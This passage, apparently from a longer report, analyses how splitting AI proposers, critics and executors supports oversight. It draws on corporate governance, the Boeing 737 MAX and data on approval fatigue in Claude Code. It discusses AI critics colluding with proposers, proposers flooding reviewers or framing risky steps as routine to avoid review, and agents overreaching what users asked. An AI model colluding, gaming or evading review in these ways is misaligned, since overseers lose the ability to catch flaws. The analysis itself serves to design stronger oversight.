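| Clears the memory and restores the original models | Little changes beyond lost experience | An unexplained tendency disappears |

The second row needs some care, because a single case could easily be a coincidence. Suppose the managers at one hospital refuse to delete the old database, and a later plan from another proposer lets the old server's licence expire, which has the same effect. If this happened at thirty hospitals, the supplier should look for a shared cause in the scoring, the memory or the models. The cause might be ordinary, such as a rule that rewards low running costs, but the managers would still want to know about it.

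None of these comparisons separates collusion from a blind spot that the critics share. To do that, the supplier could reuse the test with 50 planted flaws but show each plan to the critics twice, starting afresh each time, once with an outside consultant named as the author and once with one of the proposers. A critic with a blind spot would miss the same flaws both times. If the critics find 40 flaws in the plans credited to the consultant and only 25 in those credited to the proposers, the gap is very unlikely to be chance, and something about the authorship is leading them to report fewer flaws in the proposers' plans. The cause could be favouritism towards a familiar name, so the supplier should also repeat the test with the names removed and then with the plans reworded as well. If the gap remains without the names and closes only after the rewording, the proposers' wording contained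 a signal or at least a recognisable style.

A very capable critic might recognise the test and behave well until it ended. Drexler's suggestion of restarting copies from a saved state helps, because the supplier can copy a critic partway through a real review, change only the author's name and compare the two verdicts.

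## What do human institutions show about dividing these roles?

Companies, governments and engineering teams already have different people propose, judge and carry out plans. Their reasons vary, and each may have different implications for a pipeline of AI systems.

### Four steps in a decision

The closest theory comes from economics. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen asked why large companies survive even though their managers own little of them and so may be careless with other people's money. Their answer starts by dividing a decision into four steps.

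| Step | What it involves | In a large company | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Proposing how to use resources | Managers draft a plan for a factory | Proposers write four migration plans |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | The board of directors approves the factory | The managers sign one plan, with the evaluators' advice |
| Implementation | Carrying out the choice | Managers build the factory | Executors copy the records |
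| Monitoring | Measuring performance and giving rewards | The board reviews the results and sets managers' pay | Staff compare the records, and somebody decides whether to use the same AI systems again |

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that organisations give management and control to different people when the managers don't bear most of the financial effects of their decisions. In a small business, a few people have most of the relevant knowledge, so it is more efficient for them to take all four steps. Making those same people the owners limits the danger of combining the roles, because they then bear those effects themselves.

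An AI system bears none of the financial effects of its plans, so under the theory, the hospital's pipeline belongs with the large companies. A charity may be an even closer comparison, because nobody owns its surplus. Fama and Jensen expect even a small charity to separate management from control, although one person could run it more efficiently if honesty were not a concern. By the same reasoning, the hospital should have a separate check even on jobs small enough for one AI agent, unless the check would cost more than the likely mistakes.

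The theory expects the same people to propose a plan and carry it out, because they have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. Drexler's four tasks (proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing) closely match the theory's four steps, but he separates the proposer from the executor. The best reason for that extra split comes from computer security, since an executor that reads hostile text can't rewrite a plan that another system has already fixed.

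Pipeline designers may forget that monitoring includes giving rewards. For an AI system, the nearest thing to a reward is its training, so a developer who retrains proposers on accepted plans is doing part of the monitoring. If that developer also sells the proposers, a party that gains when managers approve plans controls which habits the proposers learn.

Fama and Jensen also expect a board to include several top managers, who can inform it about one another's proposals, and to protect those managers from being fired by a colleague. The hospital could likewise ask the proposers to criticise one another's plans and forbid any AI system to replace another without the hospital managers' consent. Auditors have a simpler rule, that whoever bills customers should not also record their payments. The hospital already does something similar by using separate software to compare the copied records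 with the originals.

The evidence for the theory is that companies, large partnerships, mutual funds and charities all show the same pattern. Fama and Jensen argue that competition favours whichever form of organisation supplies customers most cheaply, but competition has had little time to eliminate bad designs for AI pipelines. The theory is also about protecting owners from managers, and a company can do that well and still harm its customers.

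### Motive and independence

Constitutions divide power to protect liberty. The French philosopher Montesquieu argued in 1748 that people lose their liberty when one body makes the laws, carries them out and judges disputes. James Madison, defending the proposed US constitution in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), argued that written rules alone would not keep the branches of government apart. He thought each branch also needs the means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use them. A president, for example, can veto a bill and has a motive to do so, because a president who never resisted Congress would lose power to it.

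This predicts that a critic who can only give advice will be a weak safeguard, and so will a critic who gains nothing by objecting. The hospital can supply the means by letting a critic halt an irreversible step. A developer can supply something like a motive through training. Suppose a critic earns *b* for each objection that turns out to be right and loses *c* for each that turns out to be wrong. If the critic thinks there is a probability *q* that a step is flawed, objecting pays when

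*qb* > (1 − *q*)*c*, or *q* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 9 and *c* = 1, the critic should object whenever it estimates the chance of a flaw at above 10%. That threshold suits a step that deletes a database. For a step that staff can easily undo, equal rewards and penalties would raise the threshold to 50% and spare the managers many false alarms. Somebody other than the proposer and the critic has to decide which objections were right, or the critic will learn to please whoever does the scoring.

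Such a reward has the advantage of being much narrower than political ambition. Madison relied on ambition that politicians already had, but a developer who gave AI critics a general desire for influence would be creating the danger that an open agency is meant to avoid.

Engineers divide the work because designers tend to overlook their own mistakes. In a design review, people who didn't design a part examine it before anyone builds it. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, defines three kinds of independence for reviewers. Reviewers are technically independent if they took no part in the design and form their own understanding of the problem. They are managerially independent if the designers' bosses don't decide what they check, and financially independent if those bosses don't control their budget.

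| Institution | What makes it work | What it predicts for AI roles |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a board | Nobody approves or measures their own decisions | Neither proposers nor executors should choose the plan or measure the results |
| Separation of powers | Each branch can resist the others and has a reason to | Critics need the power to stop a step and a reward for finding real flaws |
| Independent verification | Reviewers work the problem out for themselves | Critics need their own data and methods, and somebody other than the proposers' supplier to direct them |

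A technically independent critic would estimate the copying time from the hospital's network records and compare its estimate with the proposer's. A critic that only reads the proposer's reasoning may accept the proposer's wrong assumption, especially if both are copies of one model and tend to miss the same errors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aircraft certification, the manufacturer proposes a design, engineers review it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can refuse to approve it. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

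This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the rules. The main figures on delegation, though, come from the Department of Transportation's inspector general and a technical review that the FAA itself commissioned.

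Boeing's design included MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. It acted on the reading of a single sensor, although the plane had two. The FAA was responsible for determining whether the design met safety standards, but it delegated much of this work to about 1,500 "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA staff, 24 of them engineers, oversaw the representatives.

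The FAA has delegated work in this way for more than 50 years, and it intended the current programme for well-understood or low-risk designs. But it also delegated the review of safety documents about MCAS, which it had at first kept for itself.

Some of the representatives knew about the problems that later caused the crashes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew of this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation.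 Colleagues largely dismissed the concerns, and nobody passed them on to the FAA.

The reviewers had enough technical independence to find the flaw, but too little managerial and financial independence for their concerns to have much effect. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The rules didn't require them to report such concerns to the FAA.

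An earlier system had given individual reviewers a direct contact at the FAA. The newer one put Boeing's managers and advisers in between, partly because the FAA's experts were receiving too many questions. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that reviewers under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't make decisions as the FAA would. He said this check was gone. It had given reviewers the kind of personal motive that Madison thought necessary.

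Such a buffer can filter out most concerns. Suppose a reviewer mentions a concern to colleagues 70% of the time, they take it seriously 70% of the time, and a manager then passes it on 70% of the time. Roughly 34% of concerns (0.7³) reach the regulator, compared with 70% if reviewers report directly. The hospital could make the same mistake by having an AI system summarise the critics' reports to save the managers' time. It would be safer for the system to rank the objections and leave all of them visible.

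Boeing also changed the design without repeating the review. In March 2016 senior managers approved a version of MCAS with more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The chief project engineer later said he didn't know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had responded so slowly. Within hours of the approval, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. A rule requiring new approval for any change that adds powers would have caught this, provided that the approvers received the full list of changes.

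### What schedule pressure did

Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, the A320neo, and senior staff on the 737 MAX kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a contract signed in 2011, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the new model in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the FAA's decision could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

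This affected both the design and the information that reviewers received. In 2013 Boeing's management rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra check on airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A representative who was supposed to act for the FAA agreed. For an open agency, the most worrying effect of such a deadline may be that the proposer learns to describe risky steps in ways that avoid close review.

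The regulator didn't always use its power to refuse, either. The committee found cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

The disaster is useful mainly for showing where a divided process can break down even when reviewers have found the problem. A single case can't show that delegated review usually fails, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily.

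### Proposals for AI institutions

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) want to build institutions of this kind for AI systems. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* argues that training on human feedback, the usual way of aligning AI, resembles a parent correcting a child and can't scale to billions of agents. It proposes "institutional alignment", in which roles and norms govern AI agents as they govern people in courts, markets and bureaucracies. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether the government's risk assessments are constitutional. Each would have its own explicit values, such as fairness or transparency. People would stay involved, but unlike Drexler, Evans and colleagues don't reserve the choice between plans for people.

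The paper is a short essay and doesn't test any such institution. Its main evidence is earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates between different perspectives in their chains of thought. Encouraging these debates improved accuracy on hard problems. This suggests that disagreement helps a model reason, but not that it restrains the model, because one model produces all the voices and training rewards them together.

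I think Evans and colleagues are only partly right that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. They give the example of a courtroom, which works whoever the judge is. But a judge has to withdraw from a relative's trial, and a lawyer can't represent both sides. Boeing's representatives also had a well-defined role, but they worked for the company whose design they were reviewing. In an AI pipeline, it matters whether the critic and the proposer are the same model, who trained them and who writes their instructions.

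### Where the analogy fails

Human reviewers have a personal stake in their work. Fama and Jensen argue that outside directors, who often earn little from a board, monitor managers because their careers depend on a reputation for good judgement. An AI critic has no career and can't be sued or fined. In *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Ma and Shleifer (2025) describe two older traditions for controlling managers, one based mainly on law and the other on private arrangements such as financial incentives. Neither works on an AI model directly, but both can work on its supplier. If the hospital's contract makes the supplier pay for serious flaws that its critic misses, the supplier has a reason to test the critic properly.

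An AI critic has no salary or promotion to lose, so it may also be harder to intimidate than Boeing's representatives were. But its supplier can make it more lenient with one line in its instructions or a few rounds of training, and the hospital's staff might not notice.

AI systems also work much faster than the people who oversee them, so an AI pipeline could easily have a worse ratio than 45 staff to 1,500 reviewers. Suppose AI critics write 1,500 reports and the hospital's staff have time to read 45, chosen at random. The staff have a 3% chance of reading any particular report. If ten reports share a fault, they have about a 26% chance of reading at least one of them, rising to about 95% if 100 reports share it. Random checks can therefore reveal a critic's recurring faults but will probably miss a rare mistake, so people should read every report on an irreversible step.

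The clearest advantage of using AI systems in these roles, rather than people, is record-keeping. The committee's investigation took 18 months and drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. An AI pipeline can save every plan, objection and revision as it happens, although the log may miss messages sent outside the permitted channels or reasons that a model never wrote down.

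The hospital can test its critics with and without schedule pressure, which nobody could do with Boeing's representatives. As in the earlier test that changed only the author's name, it could show each critic the same plan 50 times with the deadline in the critic's instructions and 50 times without. If the critic objects to the early deletion in 45 of the runs without the deadline but only 30 of those with it, the deadline is making the critic more lenient, and the managers can remove it from the instructions.

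The lessons that carry over best to AI systems don't depend on the reviewer's motives. Whether the critics are people or AI systems, the hospital can keep the proposers' supplier from choosing, instructing or paying for them, and it can let their objections reach managers directly. The lessons about motive are less certain, because AI critics have a training reward in place of a reputation, and none of these sources tests whether it works as well. If the hospital has to buy its proposers and critics from one company, it should at least write the critics' instructions itself and keep the power to refuse the plan.

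## Does plan review survive pressure for speed and low cost?

A hospital can keep the power to refuse plans but stop using that power. The best data on how this happens come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask its users before it ran most commands or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude Code showed users a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time.

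Many users had also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% let every command run, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python program. About 62% had used a mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

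A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a better agent should earn more approvals. Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked it in 937 cases (89%), including 800 where the tester had approved it. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well throughout.

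### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the agent, and benefits when the agent runs longer without interruptions. The testers weren't working in their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The planted commands were also meant to be obvious.

People did much better in an independent randomised study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants whom the agent asked every time approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw and refused the rest. Each judged only seven such actions. The two studies used different actions and settings, so the gap may have causes other than fatigue. The independent study's results were also less favourable to automation. Among its first 94 participants,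 an automatic mode that still referred some actions to the user blocked about six percentage points less overreach than asking every time, although the groups were small.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

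Other studies also found that people stop reading prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt hadn't told them enough to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show the user what the script will do.

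The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging because it suggests that many users read plans and have opinions about them. Plans arrive less often than commands and describe the work in ordinary sentences. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous. A user who sends a plan back three times over its layout may still accept a fourth version that deletes the old database too early. In the experiment with everyday tasks, people trusted flawed plans as readily as correct ones. Still, the rejection rate supports Drexler's idea of asking people to judge a few written plans, and it counts against any open agency that asks them to approve every step.

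### A default without the human check

Anthropic introduced its automated check, auto mode, in March 2026. Users had to turn it on, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended it only for isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's subscription plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* has since listed it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in new versions of Claude Code on every plan. Users can switch back, and organisations can turn it off.

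In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. The user goes back to approving actions manually only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

In an open agency, this second model would be an evaluator. Unlike advisory critics, it can stop a step. It is also partly independent of the agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. However, the same company supplies both models, so they may miss the same problems.

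The larger change is that, by default, nobody compares alternative plans or approves one before work begins. A request goes straight to an agent that chooses its own steps, and another AI system judges the risky ones as they come up. In Drexler's terms, this is closer to a unitary agent with a monitor than to an open agency, even though it uses two models.

Users can still choose to review plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and propose changes, but normally can't edit anything until the user approves its plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, one way to approve is "Yes, and use auto mode". A person then approves the plan and an AI system checks the steps, which is nearly the hospital's arrangement. xAI's *plan mode* describes a similar review in that company's coding tool, and the tool's automatic modes don't skip it. The xAI agent can also enter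 plan mode without being asked when a task looks ambiguous. In Claude Code, plan review mainly protects users who think to turn it on, who are probably the careful ones.

Approving a plan could even weaken the automated check. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions the check had missed, it found that in most cases the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the code's shared history. If the hospital's managers sign a plan with the step "retire the old database", the check may treat that as consent to delete it. The plan should therefore list what the executor may delete.

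### What happened when output doubled

People might also stop reading plans if plans became as common as commands. Something similar has happened with computer code. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the shared program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

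| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but its reviewers only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Pull requests that received written comments also took longer. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Reviewers hadn't become faster, and the company kept up by letting more of the work bypass their review.

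He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews hadn't been catching much. But these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that nobody understands anymore. Software companies can also undo most bad changes, whereas a hospital can't recover a record after its only copy is deleted.

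These results come from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI use raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, and that company-wide changes produced the rest of the increase. The target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the gain in speed but not the decline in human review.

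### Twenty-four plans a day

Suppose the hospital's supplier has one person who reviews migration plans for many hospitals, and each plan takes 30 minutes to read properly. Twelve plans a day take six hours. If faster proposers send 24 a day, reading them properly would take 12 hours. To get through them all in an eight-hour day, the reviewer could spend only 20 minutes on each. A reviewer who still spends 30 minutes on each plan finishes 16 a day, so the backlog grows by eight. After ten working days, 80 plans are waiting, which is five days of work.

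Delays begin well before the day is full, because plans don't arrive evenly. If plans arrive at random and reading times vary widely around an average *S*, a standard result for queues gives an average wait of

*S* · *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of the day that reviews take up. With 12 plans, *ρ* is 0.75 and the average wait is 90 minutes. With 15 plans, *ρ* is about 0.94 and the wait is seven and a half working hours, although the reviewer still has half an hour a day to spare. A manager who sees plans waiting a whole day will be tempted to shorten the reviews or exempt some plans from them.

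Shorter reviews miss more flaws. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious flaw, and a reviewer finds 80% of these flaws in 30 minutes but only 60% in 20 minutes. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each of 12 plans a day misses 0.24 flaws a day on average. At 24 plans a day and 20 minutes each, the reviewer misses 0.96, which is four times as many flaws for twice as many plans.

Sending the reviewer more actions can therefore make the work less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this with a model of a reviewer who tires. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If software forwards the 20 that look riskiest, including seven of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 60% of those seven, the reviewer stops about four a day. If it forwards all 500 and the tired reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops one every other day. The paper's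 results come from a model, not from observing real reviewers, but the decline that Anthropic measured over a session is consistent with them.

A hostile party could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers out or give them harmless-looking summaries. A proposer with aims of its own could also wear reviewers out by sending many trivial revisions before an important one.

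### When review pays

A review is worth doing when the loss it prevents exceeds what it costs:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + *d*.

Here *p* is the chance that a plan has a serious flaw, *c* is the chance that the review catches it, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, *k* is the cost of the reviewer's time and *d* is the cost of the delay. Suppose 2% of plans have a flaw that would cost £500,000, the review catches half of them, the reviewer costs £300 and a day's delay costs £2,000. Each review then prevents an average of £5,000 in losses and costs £2,300, so it is worth doing.

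If the decision belongs to a supplier that would pay only a fifth of the loss, review is no longer worthwhile, because it saves the supplier £1,000 and still costs £2,300. The supplier recovers the cost of review only if it bears at least 46% of the loss.

Review can also stop paying when nobody is shifting losses onto others:

| What changes | Loss prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £5,000 | £2,300 |
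| A tired reviewer catches 13.6% of flaws | £1,360 | £2,300 |
| Better proposers put a flaw in 0.5% of plans | £1,250 | £2,300 |
| An automated check first removes 89% of the flaws | £550 | £2,300 |

Dropping the tired reviewer would be right even for the patients, as long as the hospital spends the money it saves on a check that works. Anthropic makes roughly this argument for auto mode.

The other two rows depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. As proposers improve, people give them larger jobs, so the loss from a flaw may rise as its probability falls. With a flaw in 0.5% of plans, the review is worth its cost again once the loss reaches £920,000. The last row assumes that people catch half of the flaws the automated check misses. A nurse might catch more than half if the remaining flaws are ones that no AI system can see, such as allergies recorded in a notes field, but a reviewer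 who assumes that the check found everything will catch fewer. The formula also leaves out what people gain by choosing between plans or by staying in practice as judges.

Cheap plans also make review look expensive. If an engineer's plan costs £500 to write and £50 to review, review is 9% of the total. If an AI system writes the plan for £5, the same review is 91% of the total, and a manager looking for savings will notice it first.

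### A race between two suppliers

Competition makes it harder for a careful supplier to keep reviewing its plans. Suppose two suppliers, A and B, compete for £10 million a year in profit. If both review or both skip review, each earns £5 million. If only one skips it, that supplier finishes sooner, charges less and earns £7 million, leaving £3 million for the other. Each supplier that skips review also causes £5 million a year of expected harm, of which it pays £1 million. The table gives each supplier's profit after that payment, in millions of pounds, with A's first.

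| | B reviews | B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| A skips review | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

A earns £1 million more by skipping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and earn £4 million each, although they would earn £5 million each if both reviewed. Hospitals and patients together bear another £8 million of harm.

Skipping review gains each supplier £2 million in sales, so both would review if each had to pay more than that towards the £5 million harm it causes. An agreement to review would also help, but only if each supplier could check that the other kept it. ARIA gave a related reason for moving away from its gatekeeper, which was that a gatekeeper matters less once people can get powerful AI without one.

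### What pushes back

The law could set a minimum standard that every supplier must meet. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

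The Act doesn't specify how long a review must take or how many flaws reviewers must catch, so a company might claim that a prompt users accept 97% of the time is enough. A regulator who measured the result, as Anthropic did, would have good grounds to disagree. The duty also covers only some systems, such as AI that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, and probably doesn't cover software that moves records.

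Nobody knows yet whether Article 14 will preserve plan review, because it doesn't apply yet. Its main duties were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since July has delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

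Liability changes the incentive directly by making suppliers bear more of the loss. But approval prompts can weaken this effect, because a supplier can point out that the customer approved the harmful step. None of the studies here compares how much people reviewed before and after a change in liability.

Audits have a clearer method, but no better record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends them, along with rotating reviewers between tasks, having them sometimes work without AI, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. An auditor could also repeat Anthropic's test with plans, slipping 20 flawed ones into the queue each quarter and withdrawing any that the reviewer accepts. A reviewer who still catches 60% of flaws would find six or fewer of the 20 less than 1% of the time, so a score that low would be a strong sign that the reviewer had stopped reading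 carefully. Such a test costs little, but these sources don't describe an organisation that has run one regularly.

The best evidence of review holding up under pressure is for automated critics, which don't tire or delay the work much. In tests that Anthropic published in March, auto mode's check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Later, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with invented examples, and Anthropic's changes reduced the share of these that the check missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check also compares each action with what the user asked for, which is narrower than judging whether a plan is good.

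Because human attention is limited, risk-tiered review reserves it for the steps that matter most. Major agent platforms are moving this way. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's agent service separates simple confirmations from cases where a person must change the action or add information. Anthropic lets users write rules that force a prompt in every mode, so the hospital could keep human approval for deletions and payments and leave the rest to the check. But people don't write such rules well. In the randomised study, policies that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 points less overreach than asking each time. Software that learns such rules from a user's past approvals may do no better, because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns, those approvals may reflect tiredness.

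Sorting plans into tiers can help the reviewer with 24 plans catch more flaws in the same time. Suppose eight of the plans include an irreversible step and contain three-quarters of the 2.4 flaws. The reviewer spends 30 minutes on each of these and 15 minutes on each of the other 16, which fills the same eight hours. If a 15-minute review finds 45% of flaws, the reviewer misses 0.69 flaws a day instead of 0.96, and the number missed in the irreversible plans falls from 0.72 to 0.36. Somebody other than the proposer has to sort the plans, because a proposer under pressure may describe a risky step as routine, as Boeing employees planned to do with MCAS.
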